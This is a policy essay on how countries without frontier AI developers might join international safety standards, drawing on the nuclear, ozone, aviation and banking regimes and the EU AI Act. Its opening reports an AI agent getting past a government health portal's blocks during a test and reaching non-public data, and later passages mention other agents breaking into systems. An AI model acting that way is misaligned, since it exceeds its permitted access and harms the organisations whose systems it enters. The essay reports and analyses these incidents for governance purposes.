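Australia hosts no frontier developer, but in June 2026 an American developer accidentally harmed it. During an internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public spending on medicines. On 18 June it tried to get information from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public material, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*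 (2026) suggested this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The damage was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The delay in reporting the breach was more worrying. OpenAI noticed the activity in August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, when it emailed a public mailbox for reporting vulnerabilities. The company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

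The breach is good evidence that D is greater than zero for a country that builds no frontier models. It is weaker evidence of how large D is, because the argument for strict standards depends on accidents far worse than this one. The type of standard also matters. A duty to test models before release might not have prevented the breach, since the agent broke in during a developer's test. Better containment of such tests could have prevented it, and Australia would have learned of it sooner under a duty to notify the affected government.

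Members could keep the benefit of only one of these two remedies for themselves. If OpenAI contained its agents better, government websites in every country would be safer, so that part of D is not excludable. But a regime could require developers to warn members within days and promise nothing to anyone else, which would raise e and give countries a reason to join.

Withholding warnings from non-members would also be an unpleasant way to recruit them. If the regime knew of a break-in at a Nigerian hospital and kept quiet because Nigeria had not signed, it would leave patients exposed. Its silence might harm members too, since attackers can use one compromised network to reach others. A sensible compromise would be to warn any victim of an urgent threat but reserve detailed reports, and help with investigating them, for members. This would keep e fairly low, which is one reason to look for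 other benefits to offer.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, learned of the breach the weekend before the Call for Control appeared with Australia among its signatories. The breach may have influenced his decision to sign, though he could have made it already. He said afterwards that the incident showed why Australia was moving to set its own AI standards, which may include mandatory reporting by developers whose systems break into other organisations. Australia got no earlier warning, although it belongs to Pax Silica and is a close American ally.

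### What joining would cost

Joining does not slow down frontier AI development in a country that has none. If the standard requires tests before release, foreign companies pay for most of them. The government mainly pays for officials who can follow the negotiations, read a technical report and decide what to do about it.

Even a rich country can find this difficult. Australian systems had not detected the OpenAI agent. When the company's email arrived, the agency that runs the portal took five days to pass it properly to the national cyber security centre, and it took longer to reach the prime minister. A ministry with three AI specialists would have to take at least one of them off other work, such as improving the security of the tax system, to deal with reports like this.

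Still, this is a much smaller burden than developers would bear, so the cases in the table with a low C are probably closer to Kenya's position than those with C = 6. With C = 1 and no retaliation, a country joins at any level of coverage, because the seat alone is worth more than C. This fits how quickly so many governments signed the Call for Control. It is also a reason not to read too much into a long list of members, since many of them might leave if the standard began to burden them.

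Retaliation could change the result even when compliance is a small burden. In the last row of the table, where the expected R is 3, the country waits to join until coverage passes 80 percent. Fear of retaliation by a superpower may therefore keep more of these countries out than the temptation to free-ride.

It is hard to judge how large that fear should be. Australia banned social media for children under 16 and introduced other rules that affect large American technology companies. Cyprus Mail reports that this brought criticism from Washington, but it does not mention penalties. Australia is a useful ally, though, and a smaller country could not count on the same restraint. The June order showed that the American government can cut off a model within hours. But the order came out of a dispute with a company, so it does not show that the government would cut off a model to punish another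 country for its safety rules.

The United States now reviews frontier models before release, so it cannot easily object to testing itself. It may object to giving foreigners a say in the tests, or to anything that delays American companies abroad. A standard that accepted American test results would probably anger Washington less than one that required every model to pass again elsewhere. But members would then have to trust results they could not see, unless Washington agreed to share them.

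### Do safety rules slow development in poorer countries?

For many governments, the largest potential downside of joining is slower economic growth. The worry is that safety rules will delay useful AI, and that countries with few doctors, teachers and engineers have the most to lose from the delay. In their declaration at a 2025 summit in Kigali, African governments emphasized development and gave comparatively little attention to systemic risk.

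The American think tank AEI makes a version of this argument about Europe, saying that the EU's approach to regulating technology has delayed product launches, discouraged investment and left consumers worse off. If companies hold products back from a market as large as the EU's, they might skip a much smaller one like Kenya's. But AEI is criticizing European technology regulation in general, much of which has nothing to do with testing frontier models.

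*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that safety is a condition for lasting development because poorer countries have fewer resources to absorb a shock. Its strongest example is the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, which hit more than twenty government agencies and cost about 2.4 percent of annual GDP. The paper also cites an estimate that cybercrime cost African countries 10 percent of GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021. Those two figures cannot both be right, because they imply that the whole continent's GDP was about $41 billion, which is less than Kenya's alone.

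Their other evidence concerns trust. They argue that Kenyans took up the mobile payment service M-PESA partly because it had institutional backing and good security. They also contrast the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, with the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of building safety into the help it gives countries that want nuclear technology.

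These cases support spending on security at home more than a standard for frontier developers. Criminals attacked Costa Rica without using frontier AI, and better backups might have helped the country more than any test of a model in California. M-PESA's users could see for themselves whether their money arrived, but few people would notice that outsiders had tested a chatbot's knowledge of pathogens, so that test would do less for public trust.

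The two sides are also often talking about different rules. If a Nairobi clinic has to complete an impact assessment before using an AI system, the work falls on the clinic and could easily delay something useful. A test that an American developer has to arrange before release puts no direct burden on the clinic. Even if the EU code's minimum of 20 business days for outside tests delayed the release by its full length, the clinic would wait about a month longer for a new model and could keep using the old one meanwhile.

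For frontier testing, then, the argument that safety slows development is weak unless developers respond by skipping the country. A small market that writes its own test runs a real risk of this. The risk is much smaller if many countries accept the same test, because the developer does the work once and has no reason to leave any of them out. A poorer country that wants protection from frontier AI without losing access to it is therefore better off with a shared standard than with a strict law of its own.

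## What brought reluctant countries into earlier safety regimes?

Four earlier regimes, on nuclear weapons, the ozone layer, civil aviation and finance, eventually reached nearly every country, including many that had stayed out at first. Technology, money and access to rich markets did more than persuasion to bring in reluctant countries. The United States belonged to all four regimes from the start and did much of the enforcing, so their success is less encouraging for a frontier AI standard that Washington opposes.

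### Nuclear non-proliferation

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognised only five states as nuclear powers, those that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member had to forgo nuclear weapons and accept "safeguards", which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. In exchange, members could share in peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

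About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but some took decades, including France and China, which joined in 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal as legitimate.

India had clear reasons to refuse the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. The treaty's cut-off date permanently recognised China as a nuclear power and excluded India. Indian governments called this discriminatory and wanted limits that also bound the nuclear powers. In 1974 India tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to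 coordinate restrictions on sales. For three decades India had great difficulty buying reactors and fuel, but it still did not join the treaty. In 2008, at American urging, the suppliers exempted India from their main restriction after it agreed to put its civilian reactors, but not its military ones, under safeguards.

India stayed out of the NPT for forty years and still ended up with much of what members get. Its old complaint could easily return over frontier AI. If a testing regime let American and Chinese developers carry on under rules they had helped to write, but made it harder for an Indian developer to start, India would probably see it as another NPT. In September 2026 its foreign minister insisted that each nation may develop its own models, which suggests such a reaction.

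Brazil and Argentina rejected the NPT on similar grounds, and both built uranium enrichment plants that IAEA inspectors could not enter. They also distrusted each other. After military rule ended in both countries, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites in 1987. In 1991 the two governments set up a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. A four-party agreement signed that December brought in the IAEA. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, thirty years after the treaty opened for signature.

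Mutual inspection probably worked because it addressed the danger each country feared most, and neither had to accept a lower status than its inspector. Other factors, such as the return of civilian government and the wish for foreign technology, also helped. Countries that distrust an AI regime designed by great powers might likewise accept checks by a neighbour first, though most would have far less to inspect than Brazil did.

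Most NPT members have kept their central promise, but inspections had a serious gap because the IAEA originally concentrated on the material that states declared. It discovered the extent of the secret programme in Iraq, an NPT member, only after the 1991 Gulf War. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) says the agency then began to use intelligence from member governments, with strict rules to protect their sources. In 1997 the agency introduced a stricter, voluntary inspection agreement, which Brazil and Argentina long declined to accept.

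### The Montreal Protocol

Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. These gases, then common in fridges and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries had caused most of the damage, and their chemical companies were developing substitutes to sell. China and India expected hundreds of millions of households to buy their first fridge, and both stayed out.

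The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet each limit on ozone-depleting chemicals if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. But India's negotiators also wanted funding and technology as a condition for joining. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

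From 1990, members also stopped importing CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and a few years later they extended the ban to products that contained CFCs, such as fridges. A manufacturer in a country that stayed out would have lost its best export markets. The money and the trade limits arrived at almost the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more. India had bargained openly over the money, but a country that wanted to export fridges had reason to join even without it.

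Every UN member had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009, 22 years after its adoption. Rich countries ended almost all CFC production by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010. Compliance was very good, with one known large exception. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012. The following year another team traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

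An equivalent fund for frontier AI would have much less to pay for, since Kenya has no factories to convert. It could train evaluators and help ministries read test results. That would cost rich countries far less than replacing the world's refrigerants, but would give them less to bargain with.

### Civil aviation

The aviation regime is closer to what a testing duty would need, because it checks governments as well as companies. Representatives of 52 governments negotiated the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in little more than a month in 1944. ICAO is now a UN agency with 193 members, though the Soviet Union joined only in 1970. Members promise to supervise their own airlines according to ICAO's standards, but for decades nobody systematically checked whether they kept that promise.

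The crash of a foreign airliner in New York in 1990 led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to start developing a programme for assessing other countries' aviation authorities. The FAA judges whether a country can supervise its airlines, not whether any particular airline is safe. Among other things, it looks at the country's laws, inspectors, licensing and ability to fix problems. A country that passes is in Category 1, and its airlines may apply to fly to the United States. When the FAA downgraded Costa Rica to Category 2 in 2019, Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing US services but not add new ones, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*.

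The first assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities, but by 2022 some 90 percent of rated countries were in Category 1 (Federal Register, 2022). The FAA presents this as evidence that the programme works. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, however, because since 2013 the FAA has dropped inactive countries from its list, mainly those whose airlines neither fly to the United States nor share flights with American carriers. A country with poor supervision and no such flights is therefore left out of the figures, and it also has little to fear from the FAA.

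ICAO started its own safety audits in 1999 and has since audited 187 countries. It scores each country by the share of audited requirements the country has put into effect. ICAO (2025) reports that the average score was 67.71 percent at the end of 2024, eighty years after the convention, and that 133 countries scored at least 60 percent. Six countries, including Russia, had unresolved serious safety concerns. The average rose to 69 percent in 2025, according to Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*.

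Governments find it easier to pass aviation laws than to keep inspectors and make airlines fix faults. Countries get their lowest ICAO scores for resolving safety issues, continuing surveillance and qualified staff. Some governments also postpone their audits. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) counts 20 activities under the safety programme and seven postponements in 2025. The programme identified 2,862 problems that year and closed 985.

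Countries can improve quickly when they try, though. African Pilot (2026) reported that Nigeria's score rose from about 70 percent to 91 percent by April 2026. Countries can also get help from abroad. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site.

Trager and colleagues note that the number of aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Much of that decline would have happened without ICAO, because engines, navigation and pilot training all improved. Stronger evidence for the regime is that many governments changed how they supervised airlines when those airlines risked losing access to foreign airports.

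### Banking rules and the grey list

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors and central bankers from a dozen rich countries, published its first capital standard in 1988. Under the standard, international banks were to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. More than a hundred countries adopted the standard, even though the committee has no legal power over any country and offered non-members no money or vote.

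Their reasons varied. A bank from a country with weak rules could find it harder to open a branch in New York or to borrow abroad. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank later began to assess countries against the committee's principles. Copying a well-known text also saves a small central bank a lot of work. Brazil, China and India joined the committee only in 2009, so their banks had operated for years under rules their governments had no say in.

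Countries often adopted standards on paper without fully following them in practice. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, several governments in the region adopted international banking standards but let weak banks ignore them, which the political scientist Andrew Walter called "mock compliance". Some of the countries that wrote the rules also deviated from them. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets the standards, rated the EU's version of Basel III "materially non-compliant".

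The rules against money laundering carry a stronger threat. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other countries. FATF and its regional partners evaluate nearly every country against 40 recommendations, whether or not the country helped to write them. Countries with serious weaknesses that have promised to fix them go on the "grey list". FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 jurisdictions in June, including Kenya, Vietnam, Bulgaria and Monaco. Namibia, which FATF had listed on the same day as Kenya in 2024, came off the list in June 2026, according to *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026) from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs.

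Grey-listing does not formally restrict any transaction. Foreign banks, which have their own regulators to worry about, react by screening payments more closely or ending relationships with banks in the listed country. Economists disagree about how much this costs:

- Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that inflows fell by 7.6 percent of GDP.
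- Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a fall of 1.3 to 2.6 percent.

Both studies measure the loss as a share of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $120 billion, the newer range means inflows are roughly $390 million to $780 million lower each quarter. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the listing itself from what banks had already done during the evaluation, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Some older studies that Kida and Paetzold review found little or no effect. Listing probably does reduce inflows, but no precise estimate is reliable. Only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the list.

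The threat of grey-listing gets laws passed. South Africa amended five statutes in December 2022 to avoid the grey list, was listed anyway, and then spent more than two and a half years getting off it. It can delay AI rules without that risk, because no bank will cut off a South African customer over untested models.

Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. Compliance here mostly means having the right laws and institutions. It is much harder to establish whether less money is being laundered, and Lagarda and Verastegui do not try to measure that.

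### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues wanted to apply the methods of aviation and finance to AI. Their 2023 proposal is for an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies. It leaves out military and intelligence systems. The scheme has five steps:

1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up regulators and help other countries to build similar ones.
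2. A group of states founds the IAIO, which writes minimum standards together with national regulators.
3. The IAIO examines each country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies those that pass.
4. Certified countries refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell them chips and other inputs.
5. In a stronger version, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law before the IAIO will certify it.

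The final step is meant to make the threat against outsiders believable, even though carrying it out also harms members. Under the stronger version, a country that stopped enforcing the restrictions would lose its own certificate. Punishing outsiders, which normally requires members to act together, would then happen unless they acted together to avoid it. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, adds that the scheme would save years of ratification because it does not require a treaty.

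As an example of a standard, Trager and colleagues suggest that countries license models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A country like Kenya would have few or no developers to license. If it lacked the staff to supervise its data centres, the IAIO could do the technical work for it. Certification would therefore take little work for most non-aligned countries, at least under the proposal's assumptions.

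The proposal assumes that the leading AI countries take part. If the United States stayed uncertified, the stronger version would require Kenya to stop importing products built with American AI, and the same would apply to Chinese AI if China stayed out. Kenya's cost of compliance would then go from very low to prohibitive. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the agreement, but they say less about what happens if those markets never join.

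The import rule would also be very hard to apply. Customs officers cannot tell whether an engineer designed a pump with the help of an uncertified model. The members of the Montreal Protocol faced a simpler version of this problem when they considered banning goods, such as some electronics, that non-members had made with CFCs but that no longer contained any. In 1993 they decided such a ban was not feasible. A rule that covered only access to the models would be more practical, but it would put less pressure on countries that use AI without selling it.

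Another difficulty is secrecy. The IAIO's staff might need to know how the best models work to write good tests, and rival states would have a strong motive to get that knowledge out of them. The proposal reduces this risk by leaving inspections of leading companies to their own governments, and it cites the IAEA's rules for handling intelligence as a model. It acknowledges that some governments would still refuse to share what the standard-setters need. Other members would then have to trust American or Chinese regulators to inspect their own national champions, the problem aviation's outside audits were supposed to avoid.

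Excluded countries could challenge the restrictions under trade law. Trager and colleagues think they would probably survive, because trade agreements allow measures that protect life, health or essential security. The restrictions would still have to contribute to safety, and a complainant could argue that a milder measure would be enough. The defence would be stronger because the IAIO's standards were international. But a ban on Kenyan software would still be hard to justify if Kenya had no frontier developer and the software posed no danger.

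Who runs the organisation could also keep countries out. One option in the proposal is to reserve board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, while keeping a voice for the others. The leading states might not join without reserved seats, but India refused to join the NPT partly because the treaty made a temporary lead permanent. India would find it easier to accept seats that move to whichever countries are currently most advanced than a fixed list.

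Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the regime. The full proposal called for governments to agree on the proposed organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Governments have held four AI summits since then but have not created the organisation.

### An IAEA or an NPT for AI

Other proposals borrow from the nuclear regime. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes two institutions that would work together. An International AI Agency would promote research and shared access, and monitor whether countries follow agreed safeguards. It could grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes, starting with joint evaluations and later trying out inspections of data centres. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would penalise countries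 without a certified regulatory regime by barring them from importing the most advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this agreement as a possible model for a treaty with inspectors.

Belfield's best argument for the comparison is that few companies make the equipment. Each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The argument depends on frontier training continuing to need huge, visible data centres. Belfield concedes that it would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, changed this.

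A chip ban would threaten some non-aligned countries much more than others. The United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan want very large data centres and could not build them without imported chips, while Paraguay could ignore the ban for years. This unevenness may be acceptable, because a country that wants many advanced chips is also more likely to host a dangerous training run.

Trager and colleagues doubt that the IAEA is a good model. Its inspections under the NPT cover only states without nuclear weapons, but the inspections that matter most for AI would take place in the United States and China. The IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but that process is slow and political, and both countries have a veto there.

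Frontier AI standards would also have to reverse the NPT's bargain. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspection, and states with advanced technology offered to share it. For frontier AI, the states with the technology would have to accept inspection at the request of those without it. Kenya has no weapons programme to give up in return. It can offer diplomatic support and access to its market, but neither is likely to persuade Washington by itself.

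Any such treaty would need rules for leaving. The NPT lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events have endangered its interests. Finke suggests four months for an agreement that limits AI training, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. If companies learn to build faster, members would have less time to respond to a country that leaves.

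### Where the comparisons fail

| Regime | What it controls | How breaches come to light | How fast the rules change | Leading producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Scarce physical material | Inspections, satellites, intelligence | Treaty text unchanged since 1970 | Three wrote it; two joined in 1992 |
| Ozone | Gases made in factories | Measurements of the air | Members can tighten limits by vote | Inside from the start |
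| Aviation | Airlines, crews, airports | Accidents and audits | Regular amendments | Inside, but the Soviet Union only from 1970 |
| Finance | Banks and payments | Audits, bank failures, leaks | New Basel standards in 2004 and 2010 | Wrote the rules |
| Frontier AI | Models and the chips that train them | Company reports and incidents | Would have to change within months | Neither superpower backs a binding common standard |

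Of the substances that earlier regimes controlled, uranium is the least like a trained model. Enriching it takes years and large plants, and nobody can copy it. Anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them at almost no cost, and running a model takes much less computing power than training it. Controlling chips could therefore prevent a new training run but do little about a dangerous model that people have already downloaded. Chemical companies could profit from the ban on CFCs because they had substitutes to sell, but an AI developer that has to delay a release has no replacement product to make up for it.

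Breaches of earlier safety regimes were easier to detect than breaches of AI standards would be. Scientists could find illegal CFC production by sampling the air thousands of kilometres away, and an airline cannot hide a crash, but a developer that skips a test leaves no such trace. Even when Australia's Medicare portal was broken into, the government found out only because OpenAI reported it. Verifying what happens inside a data centre might help, but it would not reveal a careless test or a result the developer withheld.

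Rules for frontier AI can quickly become outdated. In 2023 Trager and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^24 operations as an example. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 a year later, and California chose 10^26 in 2025. The Basel Committee took sixteen years to replace its first standard, which would be far too slow for frontier AI. The Montreal Protocol has a better method. If members cannot agree by consensus to tighten the limits on a gas already covered, a large majority can vote to tighten them, and the new limits bind every member without another round of ratification. Governments may be reluctant to give other countries that much power over AI, but without something similar the standard would soon apply to the wrong models.

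The Financial Action Task Force's grey list works because banks enforce it. They control a listed country's access to foreign money, and they fear their own regulators more than they value a customer there. Cloud providers are in a similar position in AI because they rent out computing power. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested heavily in frontier developers or are developers themselves, so they have less reason to turn an unsafe one away. Aviation regulators can stop an aircraft from landing, but a model running in Virginia can serve users in Nairobi without any Kenyan official knowing which version they are using.

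The Soviet Union, a major aircraft manufacturer, stayed out of ICAO for 26 years, and the regime worked without it because most other countries flew Western aircraft. A frontier AI standard without the United States and China would be much worse off, since those two countries supply nearly everyone. In all four regimes, countries without the technology joined rules that its leading producers already supported, often because those producers controlled something they needed. They did not bring the leading producer into any of the regimes.

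## Can a country be covered by a standard it never joined?

The EU's AI rules bind American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe, although neither country's government agreed to them. If a developer uses the same safeguards everywhere, people in Kenya and Indonesia get part of a European standard without their governments doing anything. On the evidence up to December 2026, they would probably get much the same model as Europeans, but very few of the rights that Europeans have when something goes wrong.

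### How the Brussels effect works

The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this process the Brussels effect. It starts when regulators set a strict rule for a market too large for companies to abandon. If making a separate version for that market costs a company more than making one version for everyone, the company applies the strict rule worldwide.

*Brussels effect or experimentalism*, an article on the EU's AI Act, highlights two of Bradford's conditions. "Inelasticity" means producers can't easily move their business away from the regulated market. "Non-divisibility" means they can't separate what they supply to the EU from what they supply elsewhere, or can do so only at disproportionate cost.

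The best-known example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that has applied since 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, such as the right to see or delete it, and it binds foreign companies that serve people in the EU. To comply, companies rebuilt the systems that store data and record consent, and a second, laxer system for other customers would only have added expense.

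But companies extended even the GDPR unevenly outside the EU. In 2018 Microsoft gave consumers worldwide the law's main rights. The same year, Facebook moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one, which left them outside the law's protection. A user in Nairobi could still use much of the same software as one in Dublin, but she could no longer rely on an Irish regulator if Facebook ignored a request about her data.

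*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted that the AI Act would change what companies do outside Europe, and considered this particularly likely for large American companies whose systems the Act calls "high-risk". The prediction is still hard to test because the EU has postponed most of the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The duties for general-purpose models took effect first.

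### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), providers of models with systemic risk must also reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and run evaluations that include deliberate attempts to misuse the model. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Models already on the market then have until August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

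The Code of Practice turns these duties into specific measures, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. The Decoder noted that Meta has not. Signing does not guarantee that a company is safe from fines. *The EU AI Act*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that, under its own terms, the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

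The European Commission has enforced these rules since August 2026 and can have a model withdrawn from the EU market. It prefers to begin with technical discussions, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests.

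OpenAI and Anthropic face closer scrutiny because their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

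The Commission has few people for this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. If a developer can satisfy the Commission with a well-written document, the rules will do little to make its models safer in Europe or in Kenya.

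### Is AI compliance divisible?

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argued in April 2026 against assuming that the AI Act will spread as the GDPR did. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the GDPR made companies rebuild expensive infrastructure, but under the AI Act a company can sell an identical model everywhere and change only the paperwork. European customers get the full risk assessments and disclosures, and customers elsewhere get the minimum their own law requires. Keeping two tiers is cheap because the costly part, building the model, is already done.

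M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research group, reached the opposite conclusion in October 2025, that the Code of Practice becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it. On this view, which Schwab and colleagues also summarise, the code's safety measures apply to the model rather than to the products built on it, and customising a model for each market would be expensive.

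The two disagree less than it seems. Both expect companies to sell the same model in most places. Christoph mainly describes the documents, but he makes an exception for frontier models, where European rules may eventually force changes to the model itself if the EU specifies them early enough. Iradukunda mainly describes those changes. They still disagree about how many of the duties the EU imposes alter the model.

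A company will keep a safeguard outside Europe if dropping it there would save less than maintaining a separate version would cost. An outside test of a finished model easily meets this condition, because the company has already paid for the test and would save nothing by selling a different, untested model in Kenya. An incident report doesn't meet it, because leaving Nairobi off the list of recipients costs nothing. A safeguard that often blocks legitimate requests might not meet it either, because such a safeguard drives customers away, and the savings from dropping it could cover the cost of a second version.

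The best real test so far concerns a different part of the AI Act, the duty to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic chose to watermark the text its Claude models write. When several words would work equally well as the next one, a secret key settles the choice instead of the usual random number, which leaves a pattern that readers can't see but anyone with the key can detect. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company added the watermark to comply with EU law and applied it worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it by region.

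This is the Brussels effect as Bradford described it, and it supports Iradukunda's view. Slaughter and May suspect that Anthropic mostly wanted to save computing power, since running separate models for different regions takes a great deal of it. That motive fits Bradford's account, in which the cost of separate versions drives the effect. But Anthropic is still looking at other approaches. The watermark angered some users, and the company may switch it off outside Europe if it finds a cheap way to do so.

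The ability to read the watermark has spread less widely. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, detection is open to organisations that qualify under its EU commitments, such as regulators, media, researchers and EU civil society groups, and to some businesses with duties under the Act. A newspaper in Nairobi might qualify, but a Kenyan campaign group does not obviously fit any of the categories. So Kenyans receive marked text that many of them can't check, which is close to what Christoph predicted. Anyone can check the separate labels that Anthropic attaches to files, though.

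Companies also did some of this safety work before the EU required it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a draft of the code with what leading developers had already adopted voluntarily. Where the two overlap, a user in Jakarta may be protected by the company's own policy rather than by EU law. The law still helps, because it makes that policy harder to drop, at least for models sold in Europe.

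### What would reach Nairobi and Jakarta

The table applies the same test to the main duties. It assumes the company sells the same closed model in Europe, Kenya and Indonesia. Customers can use a closed model but not download it. A model's "weights" are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run a copy.

| Duty in the EU | Does it reach users elsewhere? | Why |
|---|---|---|
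| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Yes | The training is part of the model |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Yes | A thief could misuse a stolen copy anywhere |
| Testing before release | Yes, but not the full results | The model is the same, but the reports go to the AI Office |
| Filters and monitoring around the model | Perhaps | A company can set them separately for each region |
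| Documentation | Only what the company publishes | The rest goes to regulators and business customers |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | They go to EU and national authorities |
| Complaints, orders and recalls | No | They concern the EU market |

If a model has learned not to tell people in Berlin how to make a pathogen more infectious, it should also refuse to tell people in Nairobi. Its refusals in Berlin also protect Kenyans from anyone there who would misuse the answer. The protection may be weaker when requests are in Swahili or Indonesian, since evaluators testing for a European regulator have less reason to try those languages.

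If an agent built on the model broke into a Nairobi hospital's computer systems, the Kenyan government would have no right under EU law to be told about it. Uuk notes that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents happened and where the EU was affected. A European investigation could still help Kenya if it led the company to contain its tests better.

A Jakarta company that builds a health chatbot on the model would also have less recourse than a European competitor. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies complain when a model's developer seems to have broken the rules. The Jakarta company might be able to use the channel if it sold the chatbot in Europe, but probably not if it sold only in Indonesia. Even if the Commission had the model withdrawn from the EU market, the developer could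 keep selling it in Jakarta.

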